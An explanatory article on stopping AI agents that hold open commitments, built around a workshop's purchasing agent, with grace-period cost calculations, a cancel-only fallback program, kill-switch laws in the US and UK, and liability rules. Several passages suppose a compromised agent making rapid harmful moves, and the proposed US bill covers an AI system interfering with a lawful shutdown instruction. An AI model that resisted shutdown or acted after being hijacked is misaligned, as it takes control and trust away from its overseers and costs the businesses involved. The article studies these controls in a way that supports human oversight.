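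Article 14 of the EU's AI Act uses the same idea. It requires that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure, so that it can "come to a halt in a safe state". The Act doesn't define a safe state. A provider could argue that its system is in a safe state as soon as it stops producing output, but a customer left with an unattended trading position would probably disagree.

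The Act's list of high-risk uses includes recruitment and consumer credit scoring but not buying copper, so Article 14 would not normally cover the workshop's agent. As adopted in 2024, the Act applied these rules to the listed uses from 2 August 2026, and to AI in certain regulated products from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Firms can check the consolidated text for the date that now applies to them.

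### Winding down the workshop's afternoon

A category 1 stop for an agent could have six steps:

1. Block new commitments.
2. List the open ones.
3. Find out what happened to any that are in doubt.
4. Cancel or finish the most urgent.
5. Hand over the rest.
6. Revoke the agent's credentials.

Software between the model and its tools should enforce the block, so that the block doesn't depend on the model following an instruction. Tallam describes six things such software could do besides allowing or denying a request: pause the action, escalate it to a person, narrow the agent's permissions, modify the request, defer it, or roll back its effect. Narrowing permissions suits the start of a wind-down. The workshop's agent would lose its permission to buy but could still cancel orders and look things up.

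The boundary can be unclear. Selling the copper futures requires a new trade, but it reduces the workshop's exposure. Confirming the freight slot would commit the workshop to paying for a lorry, even though it completes an existing arrangement. A workable rule would allow trades that only reduce a position, and would require a person's approval for anything that adds a cost.

Credentials go last because the agent often needs the same ones to cancel an order as to place it.

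Suppose the manager orders a stop at 14:00, with a 20-minute grace period. The agent is working normally, and the manager only wants to switch providers.

| Matter | What the agent does by 14:20 | What the manager takes over |
|---|---|---|
| $12,000 payment | Asks the supplier, using the idempotency key, and learns that the payment went through | A delivery to expect, with the order reference |
| $50,000 of copper futures | Leaves the position open and records its purpose | A hedge, with the broker's number and the price at which the broker would close it |
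| $2,000 in escrow | Asks the inspection agent to send its report to the manager | A report to read, and a refund to claim if nobody approves the work |
| Freight slot | Gets the manager's approval and confirms the slot | A booked lorry, and two partners who have the manager's number |

The payment comes first because the other decisions depend on it. If the bank had declined the card, there would have been no copper to inspect or transport. The agent would then have released the freight slot and asked the evaluator to reject the inspection job.

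The freight slot is next, although it involves much less money than the futures. Other firms are about to spend money because of it, starting with the packing firm, whose agent will buy $600 of crates at 14:30. On the earlier assumption about daily price moves, the value of the futures will typically change by only about $90 in 20 minutes, and selling them would remove the workshop's hedge.

At 14:20 the manager revokes the credentials, knowing everything that is left to do: receive copper, watch a hedge, read a report and meet a lorry.

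With a 30-second grace period, the agent could have done little more than save its list, so it is better to update the list throughout the task than to write it after the order to stop.

### Should the agent keep its powers for a few more minutes?

The argument for a grace period rests on four premises:

1. The agent's commitments remain in force after it stops.
2. Some of them become more costly while nobody is managing them.
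3. For the next few minutes, the agent can deal with them better than anyone else.
4. If it keeps its powers for those minutes, it will do less harm than it prevents.

If all four are true, the agent should get the extra minutes. The workshop's freight slot and futures support the first two. The third depends on the quality of the records, because a manager with a complete list and a personal login could confirm the slot in one phone call and would need little help from the agent.

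The fourth premise is the weakest, because people often stop an agent after seeing evidence against that premise. Someone may have taken control of the agent, or it may be misbehaving for reasons nobody understands. Sultan Meghji, a former chief innovation officer at the FDIC, a US bank regulator, warns in American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* that an agent that makes one harmful move could make a thousand more within 20 seconds, too fast for staff to spot the problem. At that rate, Kubernetes' default 30-second grace period would allow another 1,500. Knight Capital's software lost the firm an average of about $10 million a minute while it kept trading.

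A simple test weighs the two sides. Let h be the expected harm per minute while the agent keeps its powers, t the number of minutes allowed, and L the loss that winding down avoids. A grace period is worth allowing if

h × t < L

In the planned stop at 14:00, nothing suggests the agent is compromised. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it is, and that a compromised agent would waste $500 a minute. Then h is $0.50 a minute, and letting the agent run for 20 more minutes costs $10 on average. Stopping at once would probably lose the freight slot before the manager found out about it, costing the packing firm and the labour agency $680 between them. The agent should get its 20 minutes, because $10 is far less than $680.

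Now suppose the manager sees at 14:00 that the agent is paying invoices from a company nobody at the workshop has heard of. Somebody is clearly misusing the agent, so h is the full $500 a minute. A twenty-minute wind-down would cost $10,000 to save $680. Even an 82-second wind-down would cost more than $680, and the agent could hardly finish one faster. The manager should revoke everything immediately and accept the loss of the lorry.

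Between these cases, the choice depends on how likely the manager thinks it is that the agent is compromised. With these figures, the two sides are equal at a probability of 6.8%, so a modest suspicion justifies an immediate stop.

The manager also has to choose t, because the benefit doesn't grow steadily with time. One minute might save nothing, while six might be enough to confirm the slot and save the whole $680. Another 14 minutes would then add risk for little gain.

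L is also easier to estimate than h. The list of open commitments gives a rough idea of L, but nothing similar limits h, because an agent that still has its full powers can make new commitments that aren't on the list. Blocking purchases first reduces h and gives the manager time to think. Even then, a small chance of an enormous loss can outweigh everything else in the calculation, and if people could be hurt, nobody should weigh that against the price of a lorry. A firm would do better to decide in advance which signs of trouble call for an immediate stop than to estimate h during an emergency.

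### A separate program that can only cancel

One reply to this dilemma is that the firm could stop the agent at once and have a separate, simple program wind down what it left open. The program would not use a language model, and its own credentials would only let it cancel orders, collect refunds and reduce positions. Because it would be small and predictable, programmers could test it thoroughly. Exchanges and trading firms already use something similar to cancel unexecuted orders.

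This works better than a grace period when the agent is compromised, but cancelling can also do harm. At 14:01 such a program would sell the copper futures, release the freight slot and ask the supplier to refund the $12,000. It could not withdraw the $2,000 from escrow, because a client can't do that once it has funded the job. If the supplier agreed to the refund, the workshop would have no copper, lorry or hedge, and the inspector would still be preparing to examine goods that would not arrive.

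The program may also need more than permission to cancel. To sell the futures, it would need a credential from the broker that allows only trades that reduce a position. Many services offer no such limits, and the program would then have the same credential as the agent it was replacing. Even with a properly limited credential, a thief could cancel every genuine order the workshop had.

The agent's list of commitments may also have false or missing entries if the agent wrote it while compromised. The software that passes requests from the model to the tools should therefore keep its own record, which the program can use instead.

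Storing an instruction with each commitment when the agent makes it would prevent some unwanted cancellations. The instruction for the futures could be "keep, and call the manager", and the one for the freight slot could be "ask the haulier to extend the hold". The program would follow these instructions without having to understand copper prices or deliveries. It would still miss later changes, such as a customer cancelling the order that the futures were hedging, so it should handle only what can't wait and then alert a person.

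A program like this also changes the test for a grace period, because L becomes the loss that the agent could avoid and the program could not. If the program could save all but $100 of the $680, the workshop's manager should stop the agent at once whenever the chance of a compromise was above 1%, rather than the earlier threshold of 6.8%.

### What developers ask of their models

A model can also leave a task half done by deciding to stop. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes the values and behaviour the company wants from its models, asks Claude to raise concerns before starting a task rather than abandon it partway, because an incomplete action can do more harm than either finishing or never starting. It gives the example of a surgeon, who should decline an operation beforehand if they have doubts rather than stop in the middle.

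For long tasks, the constitution asks Claude to look for ways to avoid losing time while it waits, such as putting a question to a person and keeping its choices clear and reversible in the meantime. It says a pause is most likely to be worth the delay just before a destructive action. An agent that followed this advice would check its doubts about a supplier before paying the $12,000, when stopping would still cost nothing.

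None of this permits Claude to carry on after an order to stop. Under the constitution, it should also not undermine legitimate human efforts to pause or shut it down, and should express any disagreement openly. If the workshop's manager ordered an immediate stop, the agent could point out that the freight slot was still open, but it should not confirm the slot before stopping.

The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, took a different approach to long tasks. It called for an agreed scope covering what an autonomous agent may do, which side effects are acceptable, when it must check with a person, and when its work must end. An agreed end helps with winding down, because an agent that must finish at 17:00 can avoid commitments that run into the evening, or arrange a handover at 16:30.

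OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. Under the Spec, models should serve what people value, within limits set by OpenAI and subject to human oversight, and treat instructions as usually the clearest sign of what people value. An order to stop should therefore override an earlier instruction to finish the job. The Spec's approach doesn't settle how much tidying up a person wants when they say "stop", so a manager should make clear whether the agent has 20 minutes to tidy up or must stop at once.

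Both documents describe what the developers intend, but neither shows how reliably the models comply. They also don't help in an outage, when no working model can follow them.

### Banks' fallback plans

Banks have more reason than a workshop to plan for stopping their AI. Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance services, asked 230 US banking professionals which area of AI risk their bank was least prepared for. According to American Banker, 34% chose kill-switch protocols and 38% chose reporting AI failures to regulators.

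The article's headline adds these together and presents the result as the share of banks that lack such measures, but respondents only picked their bank's weakest area. A bank can have a kill switch and still be least prepared to use it, and someone whose bank had none might have chosen reporting because that was weaker still. The survey shows that many bankers are worried about these two areas, but not how many banks can't stop a model.

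In *Who Is Authorized to Shut Off the Bank's AI?*, Duffus and May (2026), who both work for Wolters Kluwer, report the same result more carefully, as the two areas where respondents felt least prepared. They argue that a kill switch needs a named person authorized to use it, clear conditions for using it, and a tested plan for carrying on without the AI. They write that the switch "exists only on paper" if managers won't turn off a failing system because essential work would stop too.

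Meghji similarly argues in American Banker that taking an AI system offline in the middle of processing payments, with no fallback, "is its own operational incident". He recommends slowing the system down first, then restricting it, then requiring human approval, and only then stopping it completely. This sequence suits a model that has begun to make poor decisions, but it is less suitable for a compromised agent, for the reasons already given. Slowing an agent down also slows any attempt to close its commitments.

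The fallbacks that Duffus and May list, including manual processing, simpler rules and alternative systems, keep a bank's service running but don't deal with what the stopped system left unfinished. After staff take over by hand, someone still has to find out whether the last payment went through. A rehearsal should therefore include a few payments deliberately left in doubt. A kill switch the bank hasn't tested in production "isn't a control", Sumeet Chabria, a former Bank of America technology executive, told American Banker.

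A bank may not have the power to take its AI offline. Duffus and May note that banks generally get their AI from other companies, so that power often belongs to the vendor, and older software contracts typically don't give it to the bank. They also don't expect a binding rule soon. On 17 April 2026, three US regulators issued new guidance on managing model risk, but left out generative and agentic AI because the technology is new and changing quickly.

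### Emergency powers in the US and the UK

On 23 July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill that would let the US government order an AI system to stop. At the end of November, the bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

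The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require companies with the largest commercial AI systems to be able to stop their models from running, cut off users and shut the systems down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after certain serious incidents, such as interference with a lawful instruction to shut a system down, or unintended behaviour by an AI system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage.

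The bill provides no grace period or wind-down for users' open commitments. An order would have to be proportionate to the incident, so it could require something less than an immediate shutdown. When writing the rules on shutdown capability, the Secretary would also have to consider milder measures, such as slowing a system down, disabling some of its abilities, and moving operations that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. But the Secretary would not have to adopt any of them, and the only disruption the bill explicitly addresses is disruption to critical infrastructure.

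After an order, the company would have to notify users "to the extent practicable" and tell them how the order might affect them, but the notice could arrive after their agents had stopped. An appeal would not suspend the order, and the fine for disobeying could reach $20 million a day, so few companies would risk giving customers extra time on their own initiative.

An immediate stop may often be right in such an emergency, even though most of the agents it halts are working normally. Suppose stopping immediately would cost 10,000 firms $680 each, or $6.8 million in total. A 20-minute grace period would then be worthwhile only if the faulty system was doing less than $340,000 of harm a minute. The incidents in the bill could easily do more harm than that. For slower incidents, though, Congress could require each order to state whether users get time to wind down. The model company couldn't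 do this for them because it lacks their credentials and a full list of their commitments.

Gartner's *First Take* warns that an agent system tied directly to one vendor's model would break instantly if the government ordered that model offline. Gartner advises firms to build systems that can switch to another model. The withdrawal of Fable 5 in June supports this advice, because the agents that could switch kept working. A firm would still need a second model that the order didn't cover.

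The Labour MP Alex Sobel has proposed a broader power in the UK. His amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would let ministers shut down whole data centres, as well as AI systems running in them, if they had reasonable grounds to believe that AI was contributing to a security or operational failure with catastrophic risks. In September 2026 the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones put forward similar powers in the House of Lords, as reported in ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*.

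The clause, listed on Parliament's website as Sobel's *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, has no provision for unfinished tasks either. Closing a data centre would also stop the ordinary software there. If the workshop kept its cancellation program or saved task history in the same building as its agent, it would lose them along with the agent. The data centre could reopen only after an incident report and measures to prevent a repeat, which might take much longer than fixing an outage. However, the clause would require regular emergency exercises, which operators could use to practise a wind-down.

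Neither UK proposal is likely to become law. *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'* (Lloyd, 2026) quotes the Cabinet Office as saying the UK "cannot simply turn AI off". The government's reason, according to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), is that blocking models in Britain would not stop anyone from developing or misusing them elsewhere. On 19 October the government tabled its own amendment to help it learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that further legislation and a consultation with industry will follow.

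Sobel's clause would let an operator or provider apply to the High Court for compensation if ministers used the clause's enforcement powers to close premises or turn systems off. It gives no such right to customers whose agents stopped as a result.

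## Who is bound by the commitments and who bears the loss

When the workshop's agent stops at 14:00, three legal questions arise: whether the workshop is still bound, who may now finish or cancel each commitment, and who pays for the damage. These questions need separate answers because a firm can be bound by a contract that nobody there is able to carry out, and a provider can halt an agent lawfully and owe nothing for the consequences. This section mostly follows US law.

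### Why the contract outlives the agent

The main US statute on automated contracts is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA). Every state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, and New York relies on its own statute and a federal one. Under section 14, which appears in the West Virginia Legislature's *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act*, two parties' electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing or reviewed the terms.

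The drafters of the 1999 Uniform Electronic Transactions Act reasoned that when a machine makes a contract, the intention to do so comes from the people who program and use it. They regarded the software as a tool, but they foresaw programs that could learn and left courts to deal with them.

The UN's trade-law commission, UNCITRAL, has proposed similar rules in its *Model Law on Automated Contracting*, which the General Assembly endorsed in December 2024. The model law is a template and has no force until a country enacts it. Under its rules, a contract is not invalid solely because no person reviewed it. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, each action by an automated system is legally attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if the outcome was unexpected.

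Under either set of rules, the workshop and the supplier are the parties to the copper purchase. Halting the agent removes neither of them, so it doesn't cancel a contract they have already made. These points are settled law in most of the US.

It is less clear whether there was a contract by 14:00. If the order was still in the supplier's queue, it was only an offer, which the workshop could normally withdraw before the supplier accepted. But the supplier could still accept after the halt. Under section 15 of UETA, a message normally counts as received once it enters a system that the recipient uses for such messages and can retrieve them from, even if no individual knows it has arrived. In a model outage, a confirmation that arrived at 14:10 could therefore complete the contract even though the agent could not read it. If the whole host was down, the message might not count as received.

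The haulier's hold on the freight slot is less binding than a purchase. In the US and England, a promise to keep an offer open usually isn't binding unless the other side has given something in return, so the haulier might have been free to withdraw the hold before 16:00.

#### Getting out of a duplicate order

Suppose a replacement agent orders the copper a second time. Under an optional article of the Model Law, the supplier could not rely on the second order if the workshop could not reasonably have expected its system to place it, and the supplier knew, or should have known, that the workshop did not expect it. Two identical orders in one afternoon might satisfy the second condition. The first is harder to meet, because duplicate orders are a well-known hazard of restarting software.

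According to Stern and Greenwood in *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, section 10(2) of UETA lets a customer reverse a mistaken transaction if the agent offered no way to prevent or correct the error, and contract terms can't remove this right. They also call the legal effect of such errors largely untested. The section covers an individual who makes an error while dealing with someone else's electronic agent, so it would more clearly help a shopper who typed 100 instead of 1 into a shop's ordering bot than a firm whose own agent ordered twice.

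### Authority after the halt

A human agent can sometimes bind a principal even after losing permission to act. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) sets out the US rules, and courts often follow it. An agent has actual authority while they reasonably believe the principal wants the action taken. Apparent authority depends on what the other party reasonably believes because of something the principal said or did, and it can outlast actual authority.

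Suppose the workshop employed a human buyer and dismissed her at 14:00. If she ordered copper at 14:30 from a supplier who had dealt with her for years and didn't know about the dismissal, the workshop might have to pay. Similar reasoning could apply to the old agent that came back at 19:24 and booked a second lorry, because the haulier had been dealing with that agent all day and had no reason to think the workshop had replaced it.

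The objection is that software is not an agent in the legal sense. The American Law Institute defines agency as a relationship between persons, in which the agent consents to act for the principal and owes the principal loyalty. A program isn't a person and can't consent. Courts have yet to apply these principles to autonomous AI systems, according to *The Next AI Frontier*, an article by the US law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

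The objection may make little difference for the second lorry, because if the software is only a tool, the haulier can still treat the booking as the workshop's own message. The two approaches could give different results if a thief took over the old agent. If the software is a tool, the thief would be the person using it, which suggests that the workshop is not bound. Under apparent authority, a court would ask whether the workshop had given the haulier good reason to trust messages from that account. Nobody knows which approach a court would choose.

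Either way, the manager should warn the workshop's partners promptly. Under a related rule in the Restatement, a business that knows others mistakenly believe someone is acting for it can be liable to those who rely on that belief if it takes no reasonable steps to correct it. This rule would have been hard to use against the workshop before anyone there noticed the halt, but saying nothing would be riskier once the manager knew.

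### Who may finish or cancel

The workshop is a party to its own contracts, so the manager can act on them without the agent. The manager can ask the supplier to cancel, but a supplier that has accepted the order can refuse unless the contract or the law lets the workshop withdraw. The broker will normally take instructions from anyone the workshop has named on the account. With the escrow, the manager has to wait for the evaluator's decision or claim the refund at 18:00.

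If the agent's software held the only copy of the private key to the workshop's blockchain address, the $2,000 refund would arrive there at 18:00 and nobody could spend it, even though the workshop had a legal right to the money. A court can order a person to hand over a key, but it can't make a blockchain accept a transaction without a valid signature, so there may be no remedy if the key no longer exists.

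Missing records can be just as serious, and providers may not keep customers' data for long. Under the May 2025 version of its business agreement, OpenAI deletes a customer's content within 30 days after the agreement ends, with some exceptions. A firm that has lost its account should ask for its agent's logs straight away.

### What the provider owes

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* let the company suspend a business customer for reasons that include an attack on the service, a breach of its policies, a legal prohibition, a material increase in costs and the loss of a necessary supplier. Anthropic promises reasonable efforts to give written notice, but not necessarily in advance. It accepts "no liability" for any losses the suspension causes the customer.

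Several of these grounds require Anthropic to have a reasonable belief. If it suspended a customer through a careless mistake, as may have happened to Belo, the customer could argue that the exclusion doesn't apply. Even if that argument succeeded, the limits on all other claims, including those about outages, would still apply. The terms exclude indirect losses, such as lost profits and lost contracts, and cap other losses at the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months. A workshop that paid $200 a month could recover at most $2,400.

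OpenAI's business agreement is somewhat more favourable to customers. The company can suspend access if the law requires it, the customer breaks the rules, or a security emergency makes it necessary. It promises reasonable efforts to warn the customer first, to keep an emergency suspension narrow and to restore access promptly. Liability is again capped at 12 months' payments, but neither the cap nor the exclusion of indirect losses applies to gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

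Consumers get less protection. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) let them appeal against a suspension but cap the company's liability at 12 months' payments or $100, whichever is greater. Its *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, make users of its agentic features responsible for transactions made on their behalf. Users must monitor their accounts and promptly raise any errors with the bank or payment provider. The terms make no exception for when the agent is offline.

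The packing firm has no contract with the model provider, so the cap doesn't bind it. But in the US and England, someone without a contract usually can't recover purely financial losses caused by another party's carelessness. If the packing firm did sue the provider, the workshop might have to pay the provider's costs. OpenAI's business customers, for example, must cover its costs when an outsider brings a claim related to an application the customer built, and a purchasing agent that uses OpenAI's API would probably count as such an application. Stern and Greenwood found that many model providers place a great deal of liability on the companies that build agents.

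### What the payment company owes

According to the summary in ConductAtlas' *Stripe Terms of Service*, Stripe can suspend a merchant immediately if it believes that continuing would break the law, can deduct from the funds it holds any money it believes the merchant owes, and excludes liability for indirect losses. In November 2025, Stripe raised its liability cap to 12 months' fees (Stripe, 2025). For features still in preview, it limits its liability to $1,000 and can withdraw access at any time.

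These terms bind the supplier because it is Stripe's customer. If Stripe froze the supplier's account and delayed a $12,000 refund, the supplier would still owe the workshop that money.

### Disputing the card charge

US consumers have strong rights over payments they didn't authorise. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, a consumer who gives the bank adequate notice typically loses at most $50 on a credit card and up to $500 on a debit card. The bank repays the rest and can then pass the loss to the merchant through a chargeback, unless the merchant can show that the customer authorised the payment. An AP2 mandate could serve as evidence of that authorisation.

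A purchase that an agent had permission to make remains authorised after the agent is halted. If a consumer's agent had permission to book a flight, booked it, and was halted before booking the hotel, the consumer still owes the fare.

US credit-card rules also let consumers dispute charges for goods that never arrived or were not as agreed. A consumer could use these rules if an agent ordered a sofa and was then halted, and the shop never sent it. They wouldn't help if the sofa arrived on time but the agent was halted before it booked anyone to carry it upstairs, since the shop did everything it had promised.

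Under US debit card rules, if a consumer gives a card to another person, that person's payments count as authorised until the consumer tells the bank otherwise, even if the person spends more than the consumer allowed. A court might apply this to an AI agent, or might decide that software isn't a "person" under the rule. Until a court decides, a consumer who replaces an agent is safer telling the bank as well as revoking the agent's access.

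Most of these protections don't cover business purchases. The workshop would depend mainly on its contract with the card issuer and on the card network's chargeback rules.

### A standard for claims when an agent fails

Lichtenberg (2026) writes in the Fortune article *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?* that "[r]ight now, nobody has to" repay users whose AI agents lose their money. That claim goes too far for unauthorised card payments, but it is close to the truth for an authorised trade that goes wrong.

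*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes an Agentic Risk Standard (ARS). Under ARS, a customer and the agent it hires sign an agreement that defines success, and the customer's fee stays in escrow until an evaluator has judged the result. If the agent also needs the customer's capital, the customer can pay a premium to an underwriter, a firm that takes on the risk of loss. The underwriter may first require the agent's side to lock up collateral. After a covered failure, the customer files a claim and the underwriter reimburses the loss up to an agreed limit.

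In the team's simulation, the premium is

premium = p × (M − D) × (1 + λ)

where p is the estimated chance of failure, M the customer's capital, D the collateral and λ the underwriter's margin for costs and profit. Take the earlier $20,000 stablecoin conversion. With a 2% chance of failure, $6,000 of collateral and a 20% margin, the premium is 0.02 × $14,000 × 1.2 = $336. If the other agent lost the money, the collateral would cover $6,000 and the underwriter $14,000. But the cover costs more than eight times the $40 fee for the job, so many customers might go without it.

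Hua and colleagues simulated 5,000 jobs with an average failure rate of 15%. When premiums included no margin, customers bought cover for 45% of the jobs and their losses fell by 61%, but the underwriter became insolvent. When the margin doubled the premium, customers bought cover for 13% of the jobs and their losses fell by only 24%. These figures overstate the benefit to customers because they leave out the premiums they paid. The researchers chose the inputs to test the mechanism and did not fit them to real markets.

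#### Where a halt could block a claim

ARS is less well suited to an agent that goes silent. After the hired agent receives the capital, evaluation begins only when that agent submits evidence of what it did. A halted agent submits nothing, so the evaluator may never rule and the customer may be unable to claim. The standard leaves deadlines to each agreement, so a customer should insist on a clause that treats silence after the deadline as a covered failure.

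The customer's own agent can also cause a delay. If an assistant agent requested the job, that assistant must approve the release of capital, along with either its human user or the underwriter. If the assistant halts before approving, the user and the underwriter can't release the capital even if both agree. The capital is safe, but the job can't continue without a new agreement.

Outages are also harder to insure than the failures in the simulation, where each job succeeded or failed independently. On 1,000 jobs like the $20,000 conversion, the underwriter would collect $336,000 in premiums and expect 20 failures, costing it $280,000. If one model outage made 400 agents miss their deadlines, the claims could reach $5.6 million, at least until those agents came back and returned the capital. An underwriter might reasonably exclude outages, which would leave customers uninsured against one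 of the most likely kinds of halt.

ARS would also do nothing for most of the workshop's own afternoon, when the customer's agent was the one that stopped.

### Dividing the workshop's losses

Suppose the model provider suspends the workshop's account by mistake at 14:00, under terms like Anthropic's, and restores it several days later. In the meantime:

- The supplier accepts the copper order. A replacement agent then orders the copper again, and the supplier takes the duplicate back for a 10% fee.
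- Copper falls by 5.3%, the broker closes the futures position, and the price then recovers.
- The freight slot lapses. The packing firm had a firm order from the workshop, but the labour agency was still waiting for confirmation.
- The inspector submits nothing, and the $2,000 comes back from escrow.

| Loss | Amount | Who bears it | How firm the result is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced sale of the futures | $2,632 | The workshop | Settled between workshop and broker; untested against the provider |
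| Fee for returning the duplicate copper | $1,200 | The workshop | Settled if the supplier had no reason to suspect a mistake; otherwise untested |
| Made-to-measure crates | $600 | The workshop, for breaking its order | Settled, if the order was binding |
| Two cancelled workers | $80 | The labour agency | Ordinary contract law, but depends on what the messages promised |

The workshop bears $4,432 of the $4,512, and the provider, the card issuer and the payment processor bear nothing. In practice the packing firm may also absorb its $600, because suing a customer over that amount is rarely worthwhile.

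Proving that the provider had been careless would barely change the result for the workshop. Most of these losses are probably indirect, so the terms would exclude them regardless of the cap. Under OpenAI's agreement, proof of gross negligence would remove both the exclusion and the cap, but one mistaken suspension might not be enough to show it.

### Should whoever orders the halt pay?

The main argument for making the provider pay is that it decides whether to suspend while others bear the cost. In this example, calling the workshop before the suspension might have saved $4,512, but the provider had no financial reason to call. If it had to pay, it would have a reason to check its automated suspensions more carefully and to allow a grace period when the risk was low. It could also spread the cost over all its customers, whereas the packing firm had no say in which model the workshop used.

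However, a company that has to pay for every halt may hesitate when it should act. In the earlier case, an immediate stop costs 10,000 firms $6.8 million in total. Suppose the provider sees a 5% chance that its model will do $200 million of damage to outsiders. The expected damage is $10 million, so it should stop the model. But if it would have to pay for the halt and not for the damage, it would save money by waiting. This objection is much weaker if the provider is also liable for failing to stop a dangerous model.

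A second difficulty is that the provider doesn't know what its customers have at stake. One customer paying $200 a month might use an agent to write emails, while another on the same plan might use it to hold $50 million of futures. If the provider covered both customers' losses, the first would subsidise the second, who would have less reason to set a stop order or arrange a backup model. The customer can usually prevent such losses more cheaply than the provider.

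These arguments favour different rules for different kinds of halt. In an emergency, a provider with reasonable grounds for suspicion should be able to stop an agent without paying for the resulting losses. The case for exempting the provider is much weaker when it suspends a customer by mistake or withdraws a model for commercial reasons without notice.

Parcel carriers commonly cap their liability for a lost parcel unless the sender declares a higher value and pays more. A model provider could similarly limit its bill by selling cover for mistaken suspensions up to an amount the customer declared. The workshop might declare $5,000, which would cover its $4,432 loss. The labour agency would still lose $80 unless the cover extended to the workshop's partners.
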